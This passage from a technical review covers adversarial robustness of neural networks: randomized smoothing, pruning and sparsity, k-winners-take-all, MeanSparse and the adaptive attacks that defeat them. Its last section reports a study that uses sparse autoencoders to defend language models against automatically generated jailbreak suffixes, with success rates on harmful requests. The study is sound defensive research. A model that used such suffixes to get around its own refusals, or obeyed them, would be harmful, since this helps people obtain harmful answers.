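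The guarantee takes a lot of computation because p_A has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p_A with 99.9% confidence. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for 50,000 images at over 1,500 GPU-hours, and proposes a learned estimator of the radius so that each new image needs fewer passes through the network.

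Ordinary classifiers do badly on heavily noised images, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on images with equally strong noise. This is well suited to certification because the certificate depends only on f's accuracy under random noise.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

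Much of the progress since 2019 has come from removing the added noise before classification. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues placed a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the denoiser misestimates the noise and so gives the classifier unusual images. They therefore use a gradient step to adjust the noise so that the denoised image is harder to classify, and train the classifier on the resulting images. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

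| l2 radius | Noise training, 2019 | Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier, 2022 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

The newer systems also use much larger networks. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

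Their CIFAR-10 comparison is more useful for judging the training methods, because the smoothing methods share one architecture. At a radius of 0.5, plain noise training reached 43.0%. SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier, reached 63.4%, and the 2025 method reached 62.8%. At a radius of 1.0, the figures were 22.0%, 39.6% and 46.6%. Training on attacks therefore added about 20 points to these noise-based defences at both radii, and the best result at every radius tested came from a method that uses some form of adversarial training.

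The certified radii are small compared with the usual l-infinity budgets. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so an l2 radius of 3 guarantees an unchanged prediction only up to an l-infinity change of about 2/255. At that budget, certified accuracy is 29%, while the adversarially trained Swin-B kept 67% accuracy under AutoAttack. The certified figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the AutoAttack figure is an upper bound, so the true gap may be smaller.

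Two recent papers try to improve the method. A low σ gives high accuracy at small radii but cannot certify large ones, and a high σ does the opposite, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level vary between images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear version of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. The paper reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% at an l1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0. An l1 radius limits the sum of the absolute changes, which allows far fewer perturbations than an l2 radius of the same size, so these figures are not comparable with those above.

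### Why attacks must average over the noise

The definition of g also determines how to attack it. The attacker needs a perturbation d that changes the majority vote, so the attack should maximise the average of L(x + d + ξ) over many draws of ξ. Standard PGD computes each gradient from a single draw, so much of the gradient is specific to that draw, and the next step may undo part of the last one. If the random part of a single gradient is five times as long as the consistent part, averaging the gradients from 100 draws reduces it to half the length of the consistent part. Without averaging, an attack can fail even though an effective perturbation exists, much as under gradient masking. Square Attack does not guard against this failure, because it selects changes by comparing losses, and those losses now come from different draws.

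Random answers also make robustness harder to measure. Suppose a network gives the wrong answer in 10% of random draws on a perturbed image. It looks 90% robust in a single trial, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Voting over many draws mostly removes this problem, but Cohen and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can still push the vote close to a tie, which makes their prediction procedure abstain.

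### Noise shaped by the network's responses

Plain Gaussian noise has the same strength in every direction. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested whether noise concentrated in vulnerable directions works better, an idea they took from the variable responses of neurons in the brain. They used a small network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained on clothing images:

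1. Run clean and attacked images through the trained network and record how the activations of one layer differ.
2. Compute the covariance of those differences, which describes how strongly each unit varies and which units vary together.
3. Add Gaussian noise with that covariance to the layer.
4. Freeze the network up to that layer and retrain the rest on clean images for ten epochs.

The noise stays on at test time. The controls were diagonal noise, which keeps each unit's own variance but removes the correlations, and identity noise, which is equally strong in every unit. The correlated noise and both controls had the same average variance. The table gives mean accuracy over ten runs with noise in the second convolutional layer and a perturbation budget of 0.16 per pixel. AutoPGD is the version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically.

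| Attack | Full covariance | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| FGSM | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| Square Attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

Correlations in the noise made a large difference in the second layer, but not in the first. Under AutoPGD with a budget of 0.10, accuracy with noise in the second layer was 54% for full-covariance noise, 37% for diagonal noise and 26% for identity noise. In the first layer, diagonal noise was best at 56%, followed by identity noise at 50% and full-covariance noise at 49%. Full-covariance noise was best at every budget above 0.04 in the second layer, but only at the largest budget, 0.20, in the first. Noise in the fully connected layers worked less well. Quadrupling the variance raised accuracy at a budget of 0.10 from 45% to 55%, but lowered clean accuracy.

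Shaped noise also worked when Preble and colleagues computed its covariance from images with ordinary Gaussian noise instead of from an attack. Accuracy under AutoPGD fell from 72% to 69% at a budget of 0.04 but rose from 25% to 33% at 0.18. Gaussian noise can probably replace the attack because noise on the pixels has roughly the same covariance after passing through the earlier layers. The shaped noise may therefore mostly recreate strong input noise at a deeper layer.

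The comparison with Gaussian augmentation, which here means adding noise to the input during both training and testing, supports this reading. Augmentation generally protected better than shaped noise in the second layer against weak and moderate attacks, but worse against strong ones. Using both, with σ = 0.25 on the input, improved on either alone, especially against strong attacks. Shaping the layer noise then mattered much less, and clearly helped only against strong PGD and AutoPGD attacks.

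Adversarial training was better still. Under PGD with a budget of 0.10, a network whose training data was 80% adversarial examples kept 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for full-covariance noise. Preble and colleagues do not say whether they averaged their attacks over the noise. If they did not, the 57% is probably too high and the real gap wider than 17 points.

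## Sparse weights: why studies of pruning disagree

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually to save memory and computation. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, most often the smallest. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, or whole filters in a convolutional network. A related form of compression makes a weight matrix low-rank, meaning only a few of its singular values are non-zero.

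Researchers have long disagreed about whether pruning makes a network easier or harder to attack. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) mentions two experimental papers from the same year with opposite conclusions. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) still describes the findings as contradictory. It cites one study in which heavy unstructured pruning greatly reduced robustness, and another in which structured pruning alone gave nearly as much robustness as adversarial training. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) cites networks that became more robust after losing about 96% of their weights. Much of the conflict comes from differences in where the zeros are, which norm limits the attacker and what happens to the remaining weights.

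### One norm rewards sparsity and the other does not

Guo and colleagues started with a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of w·x. They measured r∞, its accuracy under FGSM, and r₂, the average l2 distance from an image to the decision boundary, counting misclassified images as zero. If the two classes are equally common and the classifier has the same accuracy t on both, then

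r₂ = (t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖₂

r∞ ≤ (t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (ε‖w‖₁)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the correctly classified images in each class. As before, an l-infinity attacker can reduce an image's score by up to ε‖w‖₁, so only images with a score above that remain correctly classified. The second line is an upper bound on robustness, so a small l1 norm allows high robustness but does not guarantee it.

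The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) both have an l2 norm of 1, but their l1 norms are 1 and 2. If an image has a score of 0.2 under both, an l2 attacker needs a perturbation of 0.2 in either case to bring the score to zero. An l-infinity attacker needs 0.2 against the sparse weights and only 0.1 against the dense ones.

Assuming equal scores can favour the sparse weights, however. Suppose the class averages differ by 1 in all four pixels. The dense weights then separate the averages by 2 and the sparse weights by only 1, so the two classifiers are equally robust to l-infinity attacks, and the dense one is twice as robust to l2 attacks. If the classes differ only in the first pixel, the sparse weights are more robust to both attacks. Sparsity therefore helps when it removes pixels that carry little information about the class.

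The MNIST experiments fit this account. Guo and colleagues trained ten classifiers to separate 1s from 7s, then pruned them in sixteen rounds, each time removing the smallest third of the remaining weights and retraining the rest. By the end, 99.74% of the weights were zero, leaving two of the 784. Accuracy under l-infinity attacks with ε = 0.1 tended to rise with sparsity until clean accuracy began to fall. But the average l2 distance fell from 2.010 to 2.001 in the first round and declined well before clean accuracy did.

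### The Lipschitz argument for deep networks

For deep ReLU networks, Guo and colleagues used the margin bound m/K, with K as the local Lipschitz constant. They supposed that each weight in layer j becomes zero at random with probability αⱼ, and proved that

average K ≤ c · (1 − η)

The constant c is a product of the unpruned layers' norms, and η grows with every αⱼ. This holds for both l2 and l-infinity attacks, so they concluded that moderate sparsity should help a deep network against both.

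The theorem is much weaker than that conclusion. In the proof, η comes from the chance that every unit in the last hidden layer is off, which makes the output constant. One of their networks, LeNet-300-100, has hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. If 90% of the weights are zero, the chance that a given unit in the second layer has lost all 300 inputs is 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion, and in the proof this must happen to all 100 units. The guaranteed reduction in K is therefore practically zero.

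Deleting weights also shrinks each layer's norm, an effect the theorem leaves out. Removing 90% of the weights at random would reduce a layer's Frobenius norm to about a third. In practice, though, pruning removes the smallest weights, which contribute least to the norm, and retraining can enlarge the remaining weights, so whether K falls has to be tested by experiment.

### Gains, then losses

Guo and colleagues pruned two MNIST networks, LeNet-300-100 and the convolutional LeNet-5, and two deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10, a VGG-like network and a ResNet-32. They trained ten copies of each and applied the same repeated pruning. Accuracy under l-infinity attacks and l2 distance both rose with sparsity until too few weights remained, then fell sharply. The l2 distance often fell before clean accuracy did, so a developer who checks only clean accuracy could miss the damage.

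They also tested two heavily pruned networks from earlier compression research against their dense originals:

| Network | Weights at zero | Accuracy under FGSM | Average l2 distance, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, dense | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100, pruned | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5, dense | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5, pruned | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

Pruning made LeNet-300-100 more robust to the l-infinity attack and less robust to the l2 attack, the same pattern as for linear classifiers. It made LeNet-5 less robust to both.

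The only l-infinity attacks were FGSM and a randomised version of it, which can badly overestimate robustness. The l2 attacks were DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Guo and colleagues noted that the ResNets resisted some DeepFool examples, and that for these the steps after the first made little sense. This suggests that the attack broke down, rather than that the networks were robust to all small perturbations. Attacks can prove that a network is fragile but not that it is robust, so the losses from extreme pruning are more certain than the gains from moderate pruning.

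### Few neurons, few directions

Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied sparsity of whole neurons and low rank instead of scattered zeros. Their explanation is that both concentrate a layer's weights in a few strong directions, and an attacker needs only one. For a layer with weight matrix W and width h, they proved that

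‖W‖₂ ≤ [(1 − τ)/(1 − β)] · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

The spectral norm is on the left and the Frobenius norm is on the right. The layer has k dominant singular values, and τ is the share of the total that the others contribute. The smallest dominant value is (1 − β) times the largest, so β measures how unequal the dominant values are. If the overall size of the weights is fixed, the bound rises as k falls or β grows.

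For l-infinity attacks the relevant measure is ‖W‖∞, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Each row holds the weights into one neuron, so this is the most that a neuron's input can change when every incoming signal changes by at most 1. The bound is

‖W‖∞ ≤ [(1 − τ)/(1 − β)] · [(√(h·r) + h·ρ) / k] · ‖W‖_F

Now k counts dominant rows, with τ and β defined for rows in the same way. Each row has r large weights, and ρ is the relative size of the rest of the row. Concentrating the weights in fewer neurons raises the bound by lowering k, while scattering zeros within each row reduces the bound by lowering r. The formula is therefore consistent with both Guo and colleagues' result and its opposite.

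Three 4 × 4 matrices of equal Frobenius norm show both effects. The first two have four singular values of ½, and the third has a single one of 1:

| Matrix with Frobenius norm 1 | Zeros out of 16 | Spectral norm | ‖W‖∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ or −¼ everywhere, with perpendicular rows | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| ½ along the diagonal | 12 | ½ | ½ |
| ½ throughout one row | 12 | 1 | 2 |

The last two matrices have the same number of zeros but affect robustness differently. Compared with the dense matrix, the diagonal one halves the effect an l-infinity attacker can have and leaves the l2 attacker's unchanged, while the one with a single active neuron doubles both.

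The bounds are loose. For the matrix with a single active neuron, the formula gives an upper bound of 2 on the spectral norm, but the true value is 1. A rise in the bound also does not prove that the norm has risen. For a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layer bounds and correct for how well the strong directions of neighbouring layers line up, since one layer may not respond to what the previous one amplified. In a test on MNIST, the result tracked the actual increase in loss under attack but was about ten times too large.

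### Experiments with the weight norm held fixed

The experiments give more direct evidence. Barsbey and colleagues first trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST, penalising the sum of the weight matrix's singular values to favour low rank. They rescaled the matrix at every step to keep its Frobenius norm constant, so the penalty could change the structure of the weights but not their overall size. As the penalty grew, accuracy under attack fell steeply. The perturbations lined up more closely with the dominant singular directions and caused larger relative changes in the hidden layer, as the explanation predicts.

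They found the same decline on CIFAR-10 in a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 2,000 units and in a ResNet-18, whether they used low-rank layers or group lasso, a penalty that makes neurons sparse by pushing whole rows of weights towards zero. The decline also appeared in a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 and a wide ResNet on house numbers. Neuron sparsity and low rank each reduced robustness to both l2 and l-infinity attacks. They attacked mainly with AutoPGD, and for networks without adversarial training they used a quarter of the standard budgets, which is 2/255 for l-infinity and 0.125 for l2.

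Two further experiments help explain why other studies saw gains. With standard group lasso, which also shrinks the weights, a very weak penalty slightly improved robustness before stronger ones reduced it. Barsbey and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects, since smaller weights help robustness and greater concentration hurts it. They also added an ordinary l1 penalty, which sets scattered individual weights to zero. This offset the harm from neuron sparsity under l-infinity attacks, but not the harm from low rank under l2 attacks, consistent with the bounds.

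Concentrated weights also made it easier to find universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool the network on many images. Raising the Frobenius norm without concentrating the weights made the network easier to attack one image at a time, but did not make universal perturbations easier to find.

### The harm persists under adversarial training

Adversarial training did not remove the difference. Barsbey and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18 and one already trained with strong neuron sparsity for ten more epochs, using various proportions of attacked images. More attacked images made both networks more robust and less accurate on clean images, but the sparse network remained less robust throughout. Adversarial training from the start, with budgets of 8/255 and 0.5, raised robustness at every level of sparsity but left the relative decline almost unchanged. The weakness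 also carried over when they trained a network on CIFAR-100 and then fitted only a new final layer for CIFAR-10.

These comparisons are less discouraging for someone who has to prune anyway. When Barsbey and colleagues removed filters from adversarially trained networks, the one trained for neuron sparsity never matched the unpruned ordinary network. But as pruning increased, it held up considerably better than the ordinary network, whose performance depended more widely on the filters being removed. Evening out the norms of the largest 5% of filters during training, and deciding how much to prune from each layer based on its compressibility, preserved much more of both clean and robust accuracy.

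The extra harm from pruning whole structures, rather than individual weights, also depends on how the pruning is done. In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) pruned adversarially trained networks and then retrained them adversarially. Their unpruned ResNet-18 had 82.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.4% under 100-step PGD at 8/255. Removing 90% of individual weights across the whole network gave 83.9% and 47.1%, while removing 90% of the filters gave 78.9% and 46.2%. Filter pruning was therefore 5.0 points worse than weight pruning on clean images, but only 0.9 points worse under attack.

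### Condition number or weight size?

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, propose a different reason why extreme pruning hurts. A matrix's condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. It limits how much a relative change in the input can grow into a relative change in the output. Heavy pruning can empty an entire row or column, which can make the smallest singular value zero and the condition number infinite. Their theorem states that

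K / (2‖W‖) ≤ condition number of W

Rearranging this gives a limit on K of 2‖W‖ times the condition number. But for a single linear layer, K is at most 2‖W‖, and the condition number is never below 1, so including it only loosens the limit. A diagonal matrix with entries ½, ½, ½ and 0 has an infinite condition number, yet it cannot multiply the size of any perturbation by more than ½. A small smallest singular value raises the condition number without helping an attacker, who benefits instead from a large largest one.

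The method itself works well in their tests. Feng and colleagues prune the weights that matter least to the loss on attacked images, train adversarially, and add what they call a condition number constraint. They tested the constraint by removing it from a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with these accuracies at 8/255:

| Weights at zero | PGD, without constraint | PGD, with constraint | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with |
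|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55.25% | 57.63% | 49.92% | 54.09% |
| 95% | 51.37% | 56.32% | 45.61% | 53.54% |

Raising sparsity from 90% to 95% reduces accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.3 points without the constraint and by about half a point with it. At 90% sparsity, the version without the constraint is hardly better than the rival pruning methods HYDRA (49.16%) and MAD (49.50%), so the constraint accounts for most of the advantage over them.

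But the constraint is the sum over layers of log(0.0001 + ‖W‖²_F), which has no separate term for the smallest singular value. Halving every weight in a layer lowers this penalty without changing the layer's condition number. The constraint is a form of weight decay that shrinks layers with small weights proportionally more. Feng and colleagues report lower condition numbers during training with their method, but they did not compare the constraint with stronger ordinary weight decay. The ablation shows that controlling the size of the surviving weights helps very sparse networks, but not that the condition number is the reason.

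They also claim that moderate sparsity improves robustness, with accuracy under PGD rising from 68.68% in the dense network to 72.76% at 90% sparsity. The 72.76% figure is hard to reconcile with the 57.63% in the table for the same architecture, dataset and sparsity.

### Sparse projections

The l1 norm also explains a result about sparsity placed in front of a network. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces an image's pixels with a smaller set of weighted sums that capture most of the variation between images. Sparse PCA makes each sum depend on only a few pixels. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compared the two. If W is the projection and a linear classifier with weights u follows it, the prediction for an image with margin m cannot change within

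- m / ‖Wᵀu‖₁ for l-infinity perturbations
- m / ‖Wᵀu‖₂ for l2 perturbations

These certificates are exact because the whole system is linear, with Wᵀu as its weights on the pixels. Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity enlarges both distances. The argument is sound for l-infinity but weak for l2. Ordinary PCA uses perpendicular components of length 1, which give W a spectral norm of 1. This is the minimum for any matrix with rows of length 1, so sparse components cannot improve the general l2 bound.

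In their experiments, Steunou and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a small non-linear network, so the exact certificates no longer applied. They kept 100 to 200 components and, on MNIST, about 5% of the weights in each. Under FGSM with ε = 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA and fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. At ε = 0.2, it was about 70% with sparse PCA and almost at chance with ordinary PCA. The lead was even larger under 40-step PGD, and sparse PCA was also better at telling greyscale aeroplanes from frogs. Its advantage was slight under Square Attack, so part of the white-box gain may come from gradients that are harder to follow.

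The gains were smaller for l2 attacks, as expected from the l1 argument. The largest l2 budget was 0.20, far below the average of 1.38 that Rony and colleagues needed to fool an undefended MNIST network, so the results provide little evidence about larger l2 perturbations. Steunou and colleagues did not include adversarial training in the comparison.

### A large gain against a short attack

In *Domain-Aware Pruning* (August 2026), Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini report the most striking recent figures for unstructured pruning. They wanted networks that work on unfamiliar kinds of images, so they froze the weights of a trained ResNet-50 and learned which ones to keep, favouring weights whose gradients had the same sign across different visual styles. They tested the result on PACS, which has seven classes of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and on OfficeHome, which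 has 65 classes of everyday object. Each style was left out of training in turn, and the table gives the average accuracy under PGD on the left-out style.

| l-infinity budget | PACS, dense | PACS, 80% sparse | OfficeHome, dense | OfficeHome, 80% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 85.2% | 67.3% | 62.2% |
| 1/255 | 46.1% | 65.0% | 24.8% | 36.1% |
| 2/255 | 24.4% | 46.2% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
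| 4/255 | 11.7% | 21.9% | 5.3% | 8.1% |
| 8/255 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 2.3% |

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, the sparse network is almost twice as accurate on both datasets. At 8/255 the advantage is gone and neither network is usefully robust, although the sparse PACS network keeps a small lead on familiar styles, 12.4% against 5.7%.

Sazdar and colleagues used a weak attack, PGD with five steps at budgets up to 1/255 and ten at larger ones, each step half the size of the budget. They did not run AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, so some of the gain at small budgets could be gradient masking. They also tested robustness only for the complete method, which adds up to 100,000 training steps to learn the mask. They did not compare its robustness with that of a dense network trained for as long, or of a network whose mask was learned without the agreement score, so the gain can't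 be credited to sparsity alone.

### Which sparsity helps, and against whom

Scattered zero weights probably give some protection against small l-infinity perturbations. The theory for linear models supports this, as do the l1-penalty experiments under AutoPGD. The safe level of sparsity varies. LeNet-300-100 still gained robustness under FGSM at 98% sparsity, but LeNet-5 had lost robustness by 99%. The adversarially trained wide ResNet was already losing it between 90% and 95%, unless training also kept the surviving weights small. There is no comparable reason to expect a benefit against l2 attacks. Guo and colleagues' deep networks gained robustness to them at moderate sparsity, but only under older attacks, and the gain had reversed by 98%.

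Concentrating the weights in a few neurons or singular directions reduces robustness to attacks in both norms, although very weak penalties that also shrink the weights give a slight gain. No form of weight sparsity in these experiments replaced adversarial training. Under attacks of size 8/255, unstructured pruning without adversarial training left a ResNet-50 with 4% accuracy on unfamiliar PACS images, while Feng and colleagues' network, with equally scattered zeros, reached 54% on CIFAR-10 because it trained on attacks throughout.

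## Sparse activations: winner-take-all layers, MeanSparse and sparse autoencoders

A layer with sparse activations blocks some signals by setting them to zero or a fixed value. Which signals it blocks depends on the image, whereas a pruned weight is zero for every image. Blocking gives a gradient-based attack less information. But a perturbation can also change which signals are blocked, and the gradient contains no information about that change. Testing such a defence therefore requires an attack that accounts for this.

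### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced every ReLU with an activation function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. In their main experiments k was 10% or 20% of the layer's size.

Suppose a layer produces (3.00, 2.01, 2.00, 0.50) and k is 2. The next layer receives (3.00, 2.01, 0, 0). If a perturbation raises the third value by 0.02, the next layer receives (3.00, 0, 2.02, 0) instead. The input to a unit with weights (0, 1, −1, 0) then changes from 2.01 to −2.02.

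Xiao and colleagues wanted these jumps, with the stated aim of making adversarial examples hard to find rather than removing them. They proved that in a wide layer the jumps are so close together that even a small perturbation will probably cross one, after which the gradient computed on the original image is no longer useful for guiding an attack. They argued that training still works because jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the image does.

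On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, the new activation function raised the robust accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 from 0% to 13.1%, and that of an adversarially trained one from 43.6% to 50.7%. Clean accuracy fell by 3.6 and 4.6 points respectively. The only black-box attack in the main tests transferred perturbations from a different network.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined this defence along with twelve others in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They first ran PGD for 400 steps and found that the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to succeed by chance. Close to an image, the loss formed small plateaus with sudden steps between them. They therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 attack steps, which takes two million gradients per image. Accuracy fell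 to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Attacks on randomised networks need similar averaging, but this network is deterministic, so the attacker adds the noise.

The 0.16% is more surprising, since the same training had given the ReLU network 43.6% under the original attacks. Adding the sparse layers had therefore removed the benefit of adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues saw this with several defences. Their explanation is that if the attack used during training can't find perturbations, the network never learns to resist them.

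Even AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a network with such a layer. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 with this activation function at 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Further attacks, including 30 restarts of Square Attack, reduce that to 7.40%.

### The MeanSparse operator

MeanSparse, from 2024, is a much milder intervention. Its designers take a network that has already been through adversarial training and insert an extra operator after its activation functions, without retraining the weights. The operator works on one channel at a time (in a convolutional network, a channel is the output of one filter). If μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the training images, then each value a becomes

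- μ, if |a − μ| ≤ ασ
- a, otherwise

The number α sets the width of the band in which the operator holds values at the mean.

The rule follows from a penalty on the l0 norm, which counts non-zero entries. Suppose the operator replaces a with the number z that minimises ½(z − a)² plus a fixed penalty λ whenever z differs from the mean μ. The minimum is either at z = μ, where the objective equals ½(a − μ)², or at z = a, where it equals λ. The mean gives the smaller value when |a − μ| is less than √(2λ), and choosing λ = ½α²σ² makes this threshold ασ. The penalty therefore makes the deviations from the mean sparse, and the activations themselves need not be near zero.

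For a channel with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.40, setting α = 0.25 gives a threshold of 0.10. Values of 0.52, 0.65 and 0.68 all become 0.60, while 0.20 and 0.75 pass through unchanged. If an attacker moves the first value from 0.52 to 0.58, the later layers still receive 0.60.

The argument for centring on the mean is that values near the mean carry little information about the particular image, so later layers can do without them. An operator centred on zero would flatten values between −0.10 and 0.10, which in this channel are at least 1.25 standard deviations from the mean and more likely to reflect something distinctive in the image.

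The same example shows a weakness of the operator, which can amplify an attacker's change at the edge of the band. If the attacker moves a value from 0.68 to 0.72, the output jumps from 0.60 to 0.72, so a change of 0.04 in the input becomes a change of 0.12 in the output.

 

These jumps can cancel out the protection inside the band. Suppose the channel's values are spread evenly from 0.40 to 0.80 and a perturbation raises all of them by 0.02. Then 45% of the outputs stay the same, 45% rise by 0.02, and the remaining 10%, whose inputs cross an edge of the band, rise by 0.11 on average. The average rise is still 0.02. Backpropagation does not account for the jumps, because the operator's slope is 0 inside the band and 1 outside it. The computed slope therefore averages 0.5 in this example, half the true average response.

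### Gains under AutoAttack and a later attack

If α is 0, the operator does nothing. If the band covers every value in every channel, the network gives the same answer for every image. For normally distributed values, the operator flattens 20% of them at α = 0.25, 38% at 0.5 and 68% at 1. The MeanSparse paper sweeps α to find settings that raise robust accuracy while barely affecting clean accuracy. A sweep scored with gradient-based attacks can overstate the robustness gained from a larger α, because a wider band also hides more of the gradient.

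The table shows RobustBench's figures for three networks at 8/255, with and without the operator. The last column shows the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced.

| Dataset and base network | Clean, without | Clean, with | Robust, without | AutoAttack, with | Best known attack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 93.60% | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 93.24% | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
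| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 75.13% | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The MeanSparse operator raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.0 to 2.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points. On ImageNet, MeanSparse reports a rise in AutoAttack accuracy from 59.56% to 62.12%.

MeanSparse acknowledges that its operator masks gradients, and tests whether the gains are real with black-box and adaptive attacks. Black-box attacks are a sensible check because they do not use gradients, but AutoAttack already includes one, Square Attack, and the largest CIFAR-10 network still scored 75.28% under AutoAttack.

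The later evaluation used AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with backward pass differentiable approximation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. The attack runs the real network on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces an operator that lacks a usable slope with a similar function that has one. The natural substitute for MeanSparse is the identity function, whose slope of 1 matches the true average response in the example above.

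This attack erased the gain for all three networks. It lowered the accuracy of the largest CIFAR-10 network by 2.18 points, leaving it 0.61 points below its base, the same network without the operator. The second CIFAR-10 network ended 2.13 points below its base, and the RobustBench entry for CIFAR-100 ended 0.42 points below. For ImageNet, *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists the MeanSparse version of Swin-L at 58.92%, which would also put it below its base.

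The comparison is reasonably fair to MeanSparse. The base networks don't have its operator, so the adapted attack on them is ordinary PGD, which AutoAttack already includes. The smaller deficits don't prove that the operator does harm, but there is no longer any evidence that it helps. The jumps at the edges of the band could explain the larger deficit.

On the current CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the two MeanSparse networks rank second and seventh. The first-place network is the adversarially trained model on which the second-place network is based. The 75.28% that Bunzel gave for the most robust model is therefore out of date. RobustBench invites adaptive evaluations for cases like this, to complement AutoAttack.

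The MeanSparse team did not expect the operator to help networks without adversarial training. This makes sense because small perturbations can greatly change an ordinary network's activations, and a narrow band around the mean absorbs only small changes.

### Sparse autoencoders in language models

Sparse autoencoders come from research on how language models work inside. Like the autoencoders that Rifai and colleagues studied, they have an encoder and a decoder, but their internal representation is much longer than the input and almost entirely zero. For a list of activations h taken from one layer of a language model,

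z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

where z is the sparse representation and ĥ the reconstruction of h. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus an l1 penalty on z. In the language model Gemma-2-9B, h has 3,584 entries and z about 16,000, of which typically between 11 and 310 are active, depending on the autoencoder. Researchers study these entries, called features, because many of them correspond to recognisable concepts.

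Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoders as a defence. Without retraining the language model, they replaced the activation h at a chosen layer with its reconstruction ĥ and ran the later layers on ĥ. They hypothesise that the sparse representation acts as a bottleneck, leaving an attacker fewer ways to influence the later layers.

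The main tests covered three sizes of Gemma 2, two Llama models and Mistral 7B. The attacks add an automatically chosen string to a harmful request to make the model comply instead of refusing. One attack uses the model's gradients to choose the string, and the other searches without them. Neither has an ε, because the change to the request does not have to be small. The success rate is the share of about 218 harmful requests that produce a harmful answer, so lower is better. The table gives success rates for the gradient-based attack.

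| Model | Plain model, no string | Plain model, attacked | Defended, no string | Defended, string made on plain model | Defended, string made on defended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 13.8% | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 29.6% | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 52.8% | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 8B | 18.8% | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 70B | 21.6% | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
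| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

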